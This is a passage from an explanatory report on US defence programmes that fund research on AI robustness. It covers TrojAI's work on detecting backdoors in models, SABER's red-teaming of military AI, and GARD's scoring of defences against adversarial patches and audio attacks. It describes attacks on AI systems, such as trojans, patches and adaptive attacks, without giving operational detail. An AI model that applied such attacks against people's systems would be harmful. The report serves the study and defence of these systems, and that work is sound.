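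*Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of DARPA's AIQ call, describes a stricter version of the rule. Nobody could work on both theory and evaluation, even as a subcontractor. DARPA expected experts in fields such as mathematics, theoretical computer science or statistics to lead the theory teams. It wanted the evaluation teams to include computational, cognitive or behavioural scientists who knew how to evaluate AI. Theory teams could try out their results on their own data, but the evaluation teams would test those results at scale.

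IARPA invested heavily in independent testing for TrojAI. Four teams did the research, led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Another four handled testing and evaluation:

- NIST
- the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University
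- Sandia National Laboratories

The final report by Reese and colleagues lists 36 authors from the test teams and 33 from the research teams. Author counts are only a rough guide to effort, but testing was clearly a large part of the programme. The test teams also did their own research, such as studying how sensitive the detectors were to their settings and whether combining several detectors worked better.

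NIST ran the research teams' detectors on its own computers, using models the teams had never seen. This kept researchers from examining a suspicious model by hand, so a good score showed that the software worked on its own. Sending out the test models and asking for answers would have been easier for everyone. NIST's approach required extra engineering from the research teams, because experimental code often needs its author to fix it when it breaks.

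CLARA leaves more of the test to the researchers. Each team proposes the problem it will work on, the data it will use and the existing systems it will try to beat. An independent team still verifies the results and designs separate scenarios for two hackathons. Letting teams choose makes sense when they work in fields as different as medicine and logistics, but they may well choose problems that suit their methods. DARPA can reject a proposal with an easy problem, so the difficulty of the test depends largely on how carefully reviewers check the choice.

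The separation is weakest in SABER. DARPA divided the programme into three technical teams, and the call invited applications only for the first:

- The research team consists of several groups that develop ways to attack AI, plus one that combines their work into a single toolkit.
- The "blue team" consists of existing military research projects, which supply the ground vehicles and drones.
- The government team plans the exercises, helps develop the attacks, carries them out and measures the results.

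The government team therefore grades an exercise in which it also acts as an attacker. It has less to gain financially than a company selling an attack tool, and some of its measurements, such as a vehicle's average speed, are hard to manipulate. But its members could still want to show that the attacks work, and the call does not describe any outside check on the team's conclusions.

DARPA's broader conflict-of-interest rules also bar a company that advises the agency on its programmes from doing research for it at the same time, unless the deputy director grants a waiver. For SABER, DARPA extended this to national laboratories and similar research centres that work closely with the government, strongly discouraging them from applying and suggesting that they ask about joining the government team instead. TrojAI's test teams came from similar organisations.

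### What a team looks like

DARPA set aside an hour for informal teaming at SABER's proposers' day and later sent everyone who had registered a list of the registrants. CLARA's applicants could circulate a one-page profile describing their skills and the expertise they were looking for.

A team does not always have to cover the whole problem. One SABER applicant asked whether DARPA wanted complete teams or partial solutions that DARPA could combine. DARPA answered that it wanted depth and quality in each area, and would give no extra credit to a "one-stop-shop". In principle, a small group with one very good technique could therefore compete with a large contractor.

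Several teams may invite the same specialist when few are available. The original SABER call allowed a subcontractor to join only one team's proposal. In its answers to applicants, DARPA relaxed this rule so that a subcontractor could join several proposals but work for only one winning team. In CLARA, a subcontractor can work for more than one winning team if it explains how it will keep the projects separate and protect each team's confidential information, but DARPA won't pay twice for the same work.

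The SRI team in TrojAI shows how a research institute and universities can divide a project. Reese and colleagues list 11 members:

| Institution | Members named in the final report |
|---|---|
| SRI International | Susmit Jha, Xiao Lin, Manoj Acharya |
| Boston University | Wenchao Li, Weichao Zhou, Feisi Fu, Panagiota Kiourti, Chenyu Wang, Zijian Guo, H M Sabbir Ahmad |
| Stony Brook University | Chao Chen |

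The team was named after SRI, a non-profit that supplied three of its researchers. The universities supplied the other eight. The team worked on both of TrojAI's main approaches to detection. One of its methods learned to recognise trojans from a model's weights. Another looked for unusual patterns in the parts of an input that the model attended to.

ARM's team depended on universities even more. It appears to have had one named researcher at the company, six at the University of California, San Diego, and two at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The San Diego group contributed a method that looked for anomalies in a model's weights. By contrast, ICSI's two named researchers both worked at the institute.

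Each university's contribution is easier to identify in what appears to have been Peraton's team. Researchers at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts worked on reconstructing the hidden trigger from the model, first for images and later for language. Indiana University researchers studied what makes a backdoor easy or hard to detect. They also worked with Perspecta, a company that became part of Peraton, on a way of analysing weights.

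Intel's partnership with Georgia Tech in GARD was smaller. Jason Martin, an engineer at Intel Labs, led the company's research as principal investigator. In the first phase, according to Intel, the partners tried to make object detection more reliable by checking whether a model's detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, if a model detects a stop sign in ten video frames, a bird in the eleventh and a stop sign again in the twelfth, the eleventh detection is probably wrong. An attacker would then have to fool the model consistently, which should be harder than fooling it once.

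Intel said its strengths were its security expertise and its broad role in computer hardware. A company like Intel can also put a successful defence into products, which a university usually can't do by itself, and is better placed to handle the paperwork. GARD's teams had to send DARPA a financial report every month and a technical report every quarter, and hold monthly calls with the programme manager. The prime contractor was also responsible for its subcontractors' work.

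### Who can take part

DARPA opened GARD to almost anyone with the right skills, including foreign organisations and individuals that complied with export controls and other laws. It expected not to restrict publication of fundamental research, and wanted the testbed to be open source. In TrojAI, researchers without an award could submit detectors to a public leaderboard, though Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more outside participation.

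CLARA is also open to foreign participants, and DARPA expects teams to release their software as open source. One applicant, who understood that another DARPA scheme barred Chinese citizens on work visas from key roles, asked whether CLARA did the same, and DARPA said it did not.

However, open research now also involves security checks. Under a Pentagon policy from June 2023, DARPA looks for signs of undue foreign influence among the people named in the fundamental research proposals it selects. For CLARA, this covers senior and key staff. The assessment is separate from the scientific review, and DARPA completes it before making the final award. A proposal that passes the scientific review can therefore still face problems because of who is on the team.

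SABER is far more restrictive. DARPA expected the work to reach the SECRET level, the middle of the three main US classification levels, and set these conditions for the lead organisation:

- It must be a US organisation that can receive, process and store SECRET information.
- At least three of its key managers must be US citizens who already hold SECRET clearances, and it needs enough technical staff with clearances as well.
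- It must plan to have enough approved facilities within 90 days of the award, and show that it can get approval for a classified computer system in the same period.

DARPA also told applicants that the lead organisation had to be able to store SECRET data by the time of the award. This favours established defence contractors, since a start-up would have to arrange secure storage before knowing whether it had won. Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Kitware are all companies. Lockheed Martin is doing its share at its Advanced Technology Laboratories in New Jersey, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

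DARPA would send its guide to what was classified only to eligible organisations. They had to ask for it within 19 days of the call and provide an assessment of their cybersecurity.

The rules for individuals depend on citizenship and clearance. The call said that no non-US individuals could take part, but DARPA's later answers left some room for permanent residents:

| Person | What they can do in SABER |
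|---|---|
| US citizen with a SECRET clearance | Lead the research and attend the field exercises |
| US citizen without a clearance | Possibly some unclassified research, but not the exercises |
| Permanent resident of the US | Possibly some work outside the classified and controlled parts, but not as principal investigator |
| Foreign student or professor without permanent residence | Nothing |

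Many of these restrictions exist for good reason. SABER's teams look for weaknesses in vehicles and drones that the military may soon use, and an enemy would benefit from a list of the attacks that worked. But they exclude many of the researchers who study such attacks. University laboratories often depend on foreign graduate students, and even a professor who is a US citizen would need a clearance to watch their own technique being used in the field.

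Publication restrictions are another obstacle for universities. Under the GARD call, a subcontractor could do open research while the lead organisation's work was restricted. When an applicant asked whether university subcontractors in SABER could publish freely, DARPA said any publication would need its approval. A doctoral student could spend two years on SABER without knowing how much of the work could go into a thesis.

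## How large are the awards, and who ends up with the money?

Most published awards for this kind of research are worth about $2 million to $5 million over two to four years. The three known SABER contracts are in the upper part of that range. Lockheed Martin's is worth $4,699,075, according to DARPA's award notice, and DARPA lists BAE Systems' at $3,888,370. Kitware says its contract is worth $4 million over two years.

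AIQ's awards vary more. In May 2025, DARPA awarded SRI International $1,768,725, less than half the $3,715,656 listed in its notice for Kitware. Kitware leads the programme's testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

The best figures for GARD come from HigherGov, whose pages are titled by award number. The University of Southern California's award reached $4,859,695 (*HR00112020009*). The University of Maryland's (*HR00112020007*) and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's (*HR00112020003*) each came to about $3.1 million. Georgia Tech described the award it shared with Intel as "multimillion-dollar" but gave no figure.

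DARPA also makes smaller awards for exploratory work. Govly's *AI Research Contract Awarded to Iowa State University* records one of $785,005 over 18 months. A newer scheme, AI Forge, would pay universities for fast projects on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems within limits) and adversarial robustness. In its 2026 request for information, DARPA suggested $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year's work. A project at the top of that range would spend more per year than any of the SABER contracts.

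| Programme | Recipient | Amount | Period | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | Lockheed Martin | $4,699,075 | From February 2026 | Award notice |
| SABER | Kitware | $4 million | Two years | Recipient's statement |
| SABER | BAE Systems | $3,888,370 | From February 2026 | Award notice |
| AIQ | Kitware | $3,715,656 | Up to three years from May 2025 | Award notice |
| AIQ | SRI International | $1,768,725 | From May 2025 | Award notice |
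| GARD | University of Southern California | $4,859,695 | January 2020 to May 2024 | Award record |
| GARD | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $3,088,765 | December 2019 to February 2024 | Award record |
| GARD | University of Maryland | $3,077,884 | December 2019 to May 2024 | Award record |
| CLARA | Each winning team | At most $2,000,000 | Two years | Call |
| AI Forge | Each project | $750,000 to $3 million or more | Up to one year | Request for information |
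| AI Research Associate | Iowa State University | $785,005 | December 2018 to June 2020 | Award record |

These amounts measure different things. The GARD figures are "obligations", money that DARPA had legally committed to pay. The SABER and AIQ figures are contract values, which can include later work that DARPA has not yet agreed to fund. The CLARA figure is a maximum, and some teams may get much less.

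TrojAI is missing from the table because its awards are harder to trace. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) shows that the Army ran the competition in partnership with IARPA, through an Army contracting office. Anyone searching for awards made by IARPA could easily miss the TrojAI awards.

### Why most calls don't name a price

In the GARD call, DARPA wrote that the funding for each award "has not been predetermined" and would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available.

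GARD proposals could differ so much that a single price would probably be too high for some teams and too low for others. One team might offer a few mathematicians working on theory, while another might defend systems that process images, audio and video, which takes more engineers and far more computing.

Applicants also tend to request the full amount when a funder publishes a ceiling. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles records requests for the Pentagon, released the values of four two-year DARPA awards from October 2024. Three were within $22 of $2 million: Brown University's was $1,999,978, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's $1,999,996 and the University of Texas at Austin's exactly $2,000,000. The University of Queensland's was $1,530,275. The list does not identify the programme or mention a limit, but it is very likely that there was one and that most of the winners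 bid right up to it.

CLARA's $2 million ceiling includes up to $60,000 in prizes for the best team at each of two hackathons, so a team that wins neither can receive at most $1,940,000. DARPA also told applicants that they would have to pay for computing from their budgets and that the $2 million included any share of the cost that a team had to pay itself. A team that had to cover a third of a $2 million project would therefore get about $1.33 million from the government.

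On the official listing for the Information Innovation Office's general call, DARPA left both the minimum and maximum award as "Not specified". Klein (2026), in *DARPA's New BAA Offers Up to $5M for AI and Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, reported a range of $500,000 to $5 million, which is plausible given the awards in the table but unreliable because the listing doesn't support it. The replacement call has no range either, and DARPA asks only that a project's cost and scale suit the office's resources and priorities.

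### How DARPA can stop paying

DARPA rarely commits the full value of an award at the start. It usually agrees to pay for a first period, called the base, and negotiates prices for later periods, called options. If the work goes badly or the agency's priorities change, it can decline the next option when the base period ends, which is much simpler than cancelling a contract halfway through.

GARD's three phases gave DARPA natural points at which to decide whether to continue funding work. The call scheduled reviews in months 12 and 29, near the ends of the first two phases. DARPA also reserved the right to fund proposals in increments, with options for continued work at the end of a phase.

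The award records show how little DARPA risked at first. All three GARD agreements in the table had a base period of 12 months:

| GARD team | First obligation | Final obligation | First as a share of final |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | $880,000 | $4,859,695 | 18% |
| University of Maryland | $186,000 | $3,077,884 | 6% |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $174,000 | $3,088,765 | 6% |

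The three teams' awards began at a combined $1.24 million and grew to $11.03 million, so DARPA had committed about a ninth of the eventual total when it signed the agreements. All three lasted more than four years. We can't infer from these three how often DARPA drops a team, because a team dropped after the first phase would have a small, short award that would be easy to overlook.

Kitware's AIQ contract shows what this looks like near the start. HigherGov's *HR001125CE017*, last updated in May 2025, gives four different figures for the same contract:

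- $3,715,656 if DARPA takes up every option
- about $1.98 million for the base period, which ran to November 2026
- about $1.73 million for the remaining work, which could continue until May 2028
- about $893,000 that DARPA had obligated so far

Kitware's announcement of a "$3.7M contract" was accurate, but DARPA had committed less than a quarter of that when the record was last updated.

Awards can grow quickly when DARPA continues funding a project. In August 2025, it exercised an option on one company's contract in AI Reinforcements, a programme on AI for air combat. According to HigherGov's *HR001124C0309*, this raised the contract's face value from $5,875,330 to $17,261,425. DARPA obligated only $1,785,000 of the increase when it exercised the option.

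Options matter more because DARPA often can't fix the price of research. In its notice for BAE Systems' SABER award, DARPA explained that the work was too uncertain, with little or no past data, to estimate costs accurately enough for a fixed price. This is partly standard wording, as the same notice cites a 2020 procedure that approves cost-reimbursement contracts for all DARPA research, provided the contractor has an adequate accounting system. But the reasoning is sound, and an agency that reimburses whatever the research costs needs some way to limit its losses.

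The arrangement moves some of the risk to the teams. A doctoral student may need five years to finish, and a university that hires one for a project with a 12-month base has no guarantee of funding for the other four. TrojAI's plan was similarly short, with a base year and one option year, although the Army Research Office told applicants that most teams would probably stay for both. IARPA later extended the programme well beyond two years.

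### What $4 million pays for

The following example is illustrative. The award is the size of Kitware's SABER contract, but the split and all the rates are assumptions.

Suppose a company wins $4 million for two years of work and subcontracts part of it to three universities. The company earns a fee of $330,000, which is about 9% of costs and within the range DARPA considered reasonable for SABER. Travel, computing and equipment take another $270,000. That leaves $3.4 million for people and overhead, of which the company keeps $1.9 million and each university gets $500,000.

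Overhead pays for things like buildings, administration and accounting. We assume the company adds $1 of overhead to every dollar of pay and benefits, and the universities add 60 cents. A researcher costs the company $190,000 a year in pay and benefits. The universities' average is $100,000 because doctoral students do much of the work there.

| | For people and overhead | Overhead | Pay and benefits | Researcher-years |
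|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $1,900,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 | 5.0 |
| Three universities | $1,500,000 | $562,500 | $937,500 | 9.4 |
| Total | $3,400,000 | $1,512,500 | $1,887,500 | 14.4 |

The $4 million award pays for the equivalent of about seven researchers working full time for two years. Less than half of the money goes to their pay and benefits.

How much research time the award buys depends heavily on who does the work. If the company kept all $3.4 million and used only its own staff, it would pay for about nine researcher-years. Subcontracting to universities buys much more time, though an hour from a new doctoral student is not worth the same as an hour from an experienced engineer.

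The example's figure of $278,000 per person-year may be somewhat high, judging by HigherGov's estimate of an average of seven staff on Kitware's AIQ contract. Over three years, that would be 21 person-years for $3.7 million, or about $177,000 each, including overhead and all other costs. At that rate, $4 million would pay for nearly 23 person-years. At either rate, a typical award supports a small research group.

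Maryland's GARD award probably paid for even less research per professor. The University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award* names six faculty members on the project. If they shared the money equally, each had about $116,000 a year before overhead. At the university rates in the example, that would not quite pay for one full-time researcher.

### The awards in proportion

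DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 could pay for more than 1,000 awards of $4 million. The three SABER contracts total about $12.6 million. Spread over two years, that is roughly 0.15% of the agency's budget each year.

The share that goes to AI robustness as a whole is much harder to determine, because DARPA's budget request groups its work into broad lines that mix many programmes, and the agency rearranged several of them for 2026. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* shows the basic research line falling from $293.1 million in 2025 to a request of zero. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* shows the main information technology line falling from $364.8 million to zero.

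DARPA almost certainly moved the money to other budget lines rather than giving up on both subjects, because it was still launching foundational AI programmes in 2026. It requested $345.6 million for one new line, which combines earlier work on electronics, command and control, and cyber systems, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*. The change makes it difficult to tell whether spending on a subject has risen or fallen since 2025.

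Part of the budget is also secret. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* covers a budget line for which DARPA requested $1,733.5 million in 2026. According to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), two projects account for most of it. The larger, DAT-06, is classified and would receive $974 million, more than the 2025 budgets for basic research and information technology combined. Outsiders can't tell how much of that money, if any, concerns AI.

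For 2027, the department wants to spend far more on AI itself. Defence Blog, a military news site, reports a request for $4.2 billion for a programme that had no funding in the previous two years. This is nearly as much as DARPA's whole budget for 2026. The department sought all of the money through reconciliation, a special budget process in Congress, rather than the annual spending bills.

The largest AI companies each spend many times DARPA's entire budget on data centres and equipment every year. Most of that money goes on building and selling AI, and companies seldom publish what they spend on making it robust, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable. But a $4 million award is too small to train a leading model, so DARPA's teams mostly have to study models that others have built. When CLARA's applicants asked whether DARPA would give them access to large models, the agency said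 it did not expect to.

AI Forge is partly an attempt to address this gap by bringing universities, leading AI companies and government officials into one forum. DARPA chose AI Forge's problems after a workshop with eight of the companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from across government. Universities are clearly interested. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information, though respondents don't have to apply.

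### What the public records leave out

The largest gap in the public record is subcontracts. A public notice lists the full amount under the prime contractor's name, even if the contractor passes on half of the money. Kitware names Scientific Systems Company as its partner in SABER but does not give that company's share. HigherGov lists no subcontracts for Kitware's AIQ award, either because there were none or because none had been reported in the first few days. The Toyota institute's GARD record lists subgrants, so some of its $3.1 million went to other organisations.

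AI Forge could make the money harder to trace, because a nonprofit will administer the forum. If DARPA pays the nonprofit, which then pays the universities, the main award record may not show which researchers received funding.

Award ceilings cause the most confusion. OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award* (2025), which covers another DARPA programme, labels each figure "Base and All Options Value", which shows that the company might never receive the full amount. DARPA's SABER notices give a single number without that label, so Lockheed Martin's $4.7 million may well include options too.

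The difference can be enormous. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) describes an agreement worth $200 million, under which the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 at the time of the award, or 1% of the headline figure. (The company's name is a coincidence. The agreement came from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and has nothing to do with DARPA's AIQ programme.)

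University announcements have the same problem on a smaller scale. Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* and the university's computer science department differ by $100,000 on the size of the same GARD award. Both figures were close to the final total, but DARPA initially committed only $186,000.

Even an obligation isn't quite the same as money spent, because the government pays only after a contractor does the work and bills for it. The databases that collect these records also contain errors. HigherGov's breakdown of the Toyota institute's funding shows a single category as 207% of the total. Such sites are safer to use for the overall amount and the dates than for the details.

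Classified work may not appear in the records. Classification doesn't always hide an award, since DARPA published notices for SABER even though much of the research is secret. But the public has no way to count the awards that it does hide, so any total for US military spending on AI robustness is likely to be too low.

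## How did DARPA's GARD programme turn robustness into a score?

DARPA scored each GARD defence with two simple fractions. The first was the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that the defence recovered. The second compared that recovery with an older defence's. But DARPA set some of the final targets so high that even a perfect defence could miss them.

### What the tests had to include

In its call for GARD proposals, DARPA wrote that much of the work on images used data sets "too simple to functionally evaluate largescale ML-based defenses". It wanted data on the scale of ImageNet, whose most widely used version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A defence that protects a model reading handwritten digits may fail on photographs, which give an attacker far more pixels to alter and categories to confuse.

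Every team building defences had to work on still images and on sound, video or both. Most earlier research dealt only with images, and DARPA worried that this left weaknesses in other systems unexplored. At the time, it knew of no published attack on audio that worked in the physical world.

DARPA did not explain why it allowed only published attacks. The rule gave all the teams the same threats, and it probably made an open programme easier to run, since nobody would use public money to invent new attacks.

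Each test also had to include a description of the attacker's goals and abilities, because an accuracy figure means little for security without one. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for GARD's testing software, Armory, describes a case where a model sorts overhead images into 45 types of scene and a person at most glances at the results. The attacker wants to avoid detection or draw attention to the wrong place. They must prepare in advance a single alteration that works on many images, and it should not be obvious at a glance. They may also use a patch covering up to a quarter of the image, though a patch that size would be easy to notice.

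DARPA ruled out military data because GARD was basic research, but several of the tasks resembled military analysis, such as finding objects in satellite images and classifying land from radar. The data sets were public, and some were much smaller than DARPA had asked for. The data set for classifying overhead scenes had 31,500 images, about a fortieth of ImageNet.

### How the tests grew harder

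DARPA planned to make the tests more difficult in each phase, with at least one test in the physical world every time.

| Phase | Length | Sensors | New difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One at a time | Finding, locating and classifying objects; recognising one of 20 speakers with the same accent |
| 2 | 18 months | Several of the same kind, such as two cameras | Prediction; black-box attacks; combined attacks; backdoors |
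| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds together, such as sound and video | White-box attacks with more resources; defences that adapt or gather more data |

The evaluators gave attackers full knowledge of a model before the third phase. The overhead-image scenario, which dates from June 2020, already included white-box attacks, as well as adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it.

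Adding a depth sensor improved object detection but did little to reduce the damage from attacks. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports results for simulated street scenes using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model locates and labels objects. With colour images alone, an adversarial patch cut the score from 0.79 to 0.38. With colour and depth together, an attack on both cut it from 0.90 to 0.50. These tests used only 20 images, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

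### Two scores from four accuracies

To score a defence, DARPA needed four measurements of accuracy on the same task:

- *N*, with no attack and no defence
- *P*, under attack with no defence
- *B*, under attack with the baseline defence, an existing method used for comparison
- *M*, under attack with the new defence

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

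DFOM = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

DIBD = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an attack reduces this to 10%. The baseline defence raises accuracy to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 percentage points lost, so its DFOM is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. The baseline recovers 30 points, so the DIBD is 0.40/0.30 = 1.33.

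A DFOM of 1 means that the attack no longer does any damage, and a DIBD above 1 means that the new defence beats the older baseline defence. DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios because some are easier to defend, and the baseline should also do better in those.

DARPA also listed a simpler measure, *N* − *M*, the accuracy still missing with the new defence in place, but warned that it "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". For example, if a weak attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% and a weak defence raises it to 86%, only four points are missing, which looks excellent. The DFOM is only 0.20, because the defence has recovered one of the five points lost.

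DIBD has a different weakness, which is that a bad baseline inflates it. If the baseline in the first example had recovered only one point, a new defence that recovered ten points would have a DIBD of 10, even though it left most of the damage in place. This is a good reason for the evaluation team to set up the baselines, as it did in GARD.

Neither DFOM nor DIBD measures how a defence affects performance when nobody is attacking. In a study of speaker recognition, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. Training against fairly strong attacks lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary speech from 100% to 70.9%. DARPA did plan to consider other measures alongside the two scores, including false alarms, computing time and energy use.

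### Targets that a perfect defence could miss

DARPA set targets for both scores in every phase:

| Type of data | Phase 1: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 2: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 3: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.7 / 10 | Above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.7 / 10 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

The example defence, which scores 0.50 and 1.33, would pass the first phase. To pass the second phase for images, it would need an accuracy above 70% under attack. But to reach a DIBD above 3 in the final phase, it would need an accuracy above 100%.

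A defence can't normally do better than undo all the damage, so *M* is normally at most *N* and DIBD is at most (*N* − *P*)/(*B* − *P*). In the example, that limit is 0.80/0.30 = 2.67, because the baseline has already recovered three-eighths of the lost accuracy. A DIBD above 3 is possible only when the baseline recovers less than a third of the loss.

For sound and video, a DIBD above 100 requires a baseline that recovers less than 1% of the loss, which in the example means raising accuracy from 10% to less than 10.8%. DARPA probably expected baselines about that weak, because there had been so little research on defending sound and video. If so, meeting the target depends more on how weak the baseline is than on how well the new defence works.

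GARD allowed teams to use a better model than the one the evaluators supplied, and a team could get *M* above *N* by doing so. Part of its score would then come from the better model rather than from the defence.

The baselines GARD's evaluators measured show how erratic the score can be. The last column of the table below gives the DIBD of a defence that restores all the lost accuracy.

| Test | *N* | *P* | *B* | DIBD of a perfect defence |
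|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images, one alteration for all images | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 2.56 |
| Overhead images, patch | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −35 |
| Video, faint changes to frames | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| Video, altered border over 10% of the frame | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 30.7 |
| Video, altered border over 15% of the frame | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 92 |
| Video, altered border over 20% of the frame | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Undefined |

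In the overhead-image patch test, the model performed slightly worse with the baseline defence than with no defence, so a perfect new defence would get a large negative score. For video, a perfect defence could score from 1.14 to 92 depending on the attack, or get no score.

The video tests used 100 clips, so each clip counted for 0.01 of the accuracy, and the smallest measurable improvement for a baseline was also 0.01. Even a defence with 100% accuracy under attack therefore could not score above 100, which made the final DIBD target impossible to meet on a test of that size.

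The baseline for overhead images was also tested under easier conditions than a new defence would be. Its 40% accuracy was measured under an attack designed against the undefended model, whereas the scenario called for adaptive attacks on new defences. Comparing a new defence's accuracy with that 40% would therefore make the defence look worse than it was.

It isn't entirely clear what counted as meeting a target either. DARPA wrote that the goals used "DFOM or DIBD", so a team may not have needed both. It also wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. This could mean that 90% of the samples had to reach the target, or that only the best 10% had to, a far easier test. The first reading makes more sense for a security programme, but the wording fits the second at least as well.

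### The tools

GARD's most visible results are its tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) announced that it had publicly released four sets of these tools, built by Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

Armory, the testbed, runs a model on normal data, attacks it, adds a defence and runs it again. This produces the accuracies used to calculate the scores. Most of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began outside GARD, though the programme paid to extend it.

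APRICOT is a data set of 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. Each of the 60 patches is designed to make a model detect a particular object that isn't there. Because the patches are already in the photographs, every team faces the same attacks, but nobody can redesign a patch to get around a new defence. The evaluators later used a second version with green screens in the scenes so they could insert new patches digitally.

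Google contributed a set of defences that it knew didn't work. Researchers could practise finding the flaws in these before judging their own defences. This was sensible to fund, since researchers in this field often overestimate their defences by testing them badly.

Armory now exists as a newer library developed with Army support. Its developers archived the original GARD version in 2024.

### How well the defences worked

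Two GARD-funded projects published enough detail for an outsider to work out their scores. The teams tested their own defences, so these scores are not official GARD results.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) presented SAC, a defence that finds adversarial patches in an image and blacks them out. One model marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes, and blacks out every square that roughly matches the marked pixels. If the first model's marking is accurate enough, this is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. The image then goes to an ordinary object detector.

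Training the first model against attacks on itself produced most of the benefit, raising the detector's score under adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5 out of 100. Covering whole squares raised it further, to 44.0. SAC did not reduce the detector's score on images without patches.

Joshi and colleagues defended a system that identifies people by voice. They used a vocoder, software that rebuilds speech from a compressed description and should remove the attacker's added noise in the process. The tests followed the setup of a GARD evaluation, with 40 speakers and 1,283 recordings.

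In the table below, the SAC figures are mean average precision out of 100, for patches of 100 by 100 pixels, and the baseline is JPEG compression, which can blur away an attacker's changes. The vocoder figures are percentages of speakers correctly identified, and the baseline is adversarial training.

| Defence and attacker | *N* | *P* | *B* | *M* | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, attacker ignores the defence | 49.0 | 14.4 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 0.88 | 1.34 |
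| SAC, attacker adapts to it | 49.0 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 0.86 | 8.22 |
| Vocoder, attacker approximates it | 100.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 99.5 | 0.995 | 5.03 |
| Vocoder, attacker has its full details | 100.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

SAC did slightly worse against the stronger attacker, yet its DIBD was six times as high because the baseline it was compared with had collapsed. DFOM hardly changed and gives a much more accurate picture of SAC's performance.

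The vocoder was almost perfect against an attacker who could only approximate how it worked, but almost useless against one who had its full details and could calculate exactly which changes would do the most damage. A simpler defence in the same study added random noise to the recording and retrained the model to cope with it. This kept accuracy at 97.7% against an attack of the same strength, but accuracy fell to 18.9% when the attacker's noise was ten times as strong.

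Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on 138 of the photographs in APRICOT, where it cut the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. That is a large relative improvement, but it is a drop from only 11 successful attacks to three. The undefended model already resisted most of the patches, probably because their designers had made them to fool other models.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable to SAC. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94,000 images and 94 types of patch. SAC roughly doubled the models' average precision at finding people, from 30.7 to 60.9 out of 100, while the best defence reached 76.5. SAC gave no improvement against one type of patch designed to look natural. Against another type, AdvCloak, average precision with SAC was 4.2, but it rose to 71.3 after the researchers retrained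 SAC on their larger collection of other patches.

Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks could easily bypass SAC, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that such attacks barely affected it. The two groups used different models and patches, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But Liu and colleagues had tested SAC against the strongest attack they could find, and in this field other researchers quite often find a stronger one later.

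No public record seems to show that GARD met its targets. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the tools but gives no scores, and DARPA does not appear to have published a final report. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the office that ran GARD, says in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that the programme built "state-of-the-art defenses" and gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gives no figures, and a defence can be the best available and still fall well short of a DFOM of 0.95.

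The published results suggest partial success. SAC's DFOM of 0.86 would have met the second-phase target but not the third. The vocoder met the final DFOM target against the weaker attacker, but with that baseline, no defence could have had a DIBD much above 5.

GARD made less progress on theory, its first objective. In his interview with the Open Source Initiative, programme manager Bruce Draper said that "the practice is ahead of the theory". He contrasted the field with encryption, where key length indicates the level of security, because there was not yet a similar indicator for defended AI models.

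### Where defences stand in 2025 and 2026

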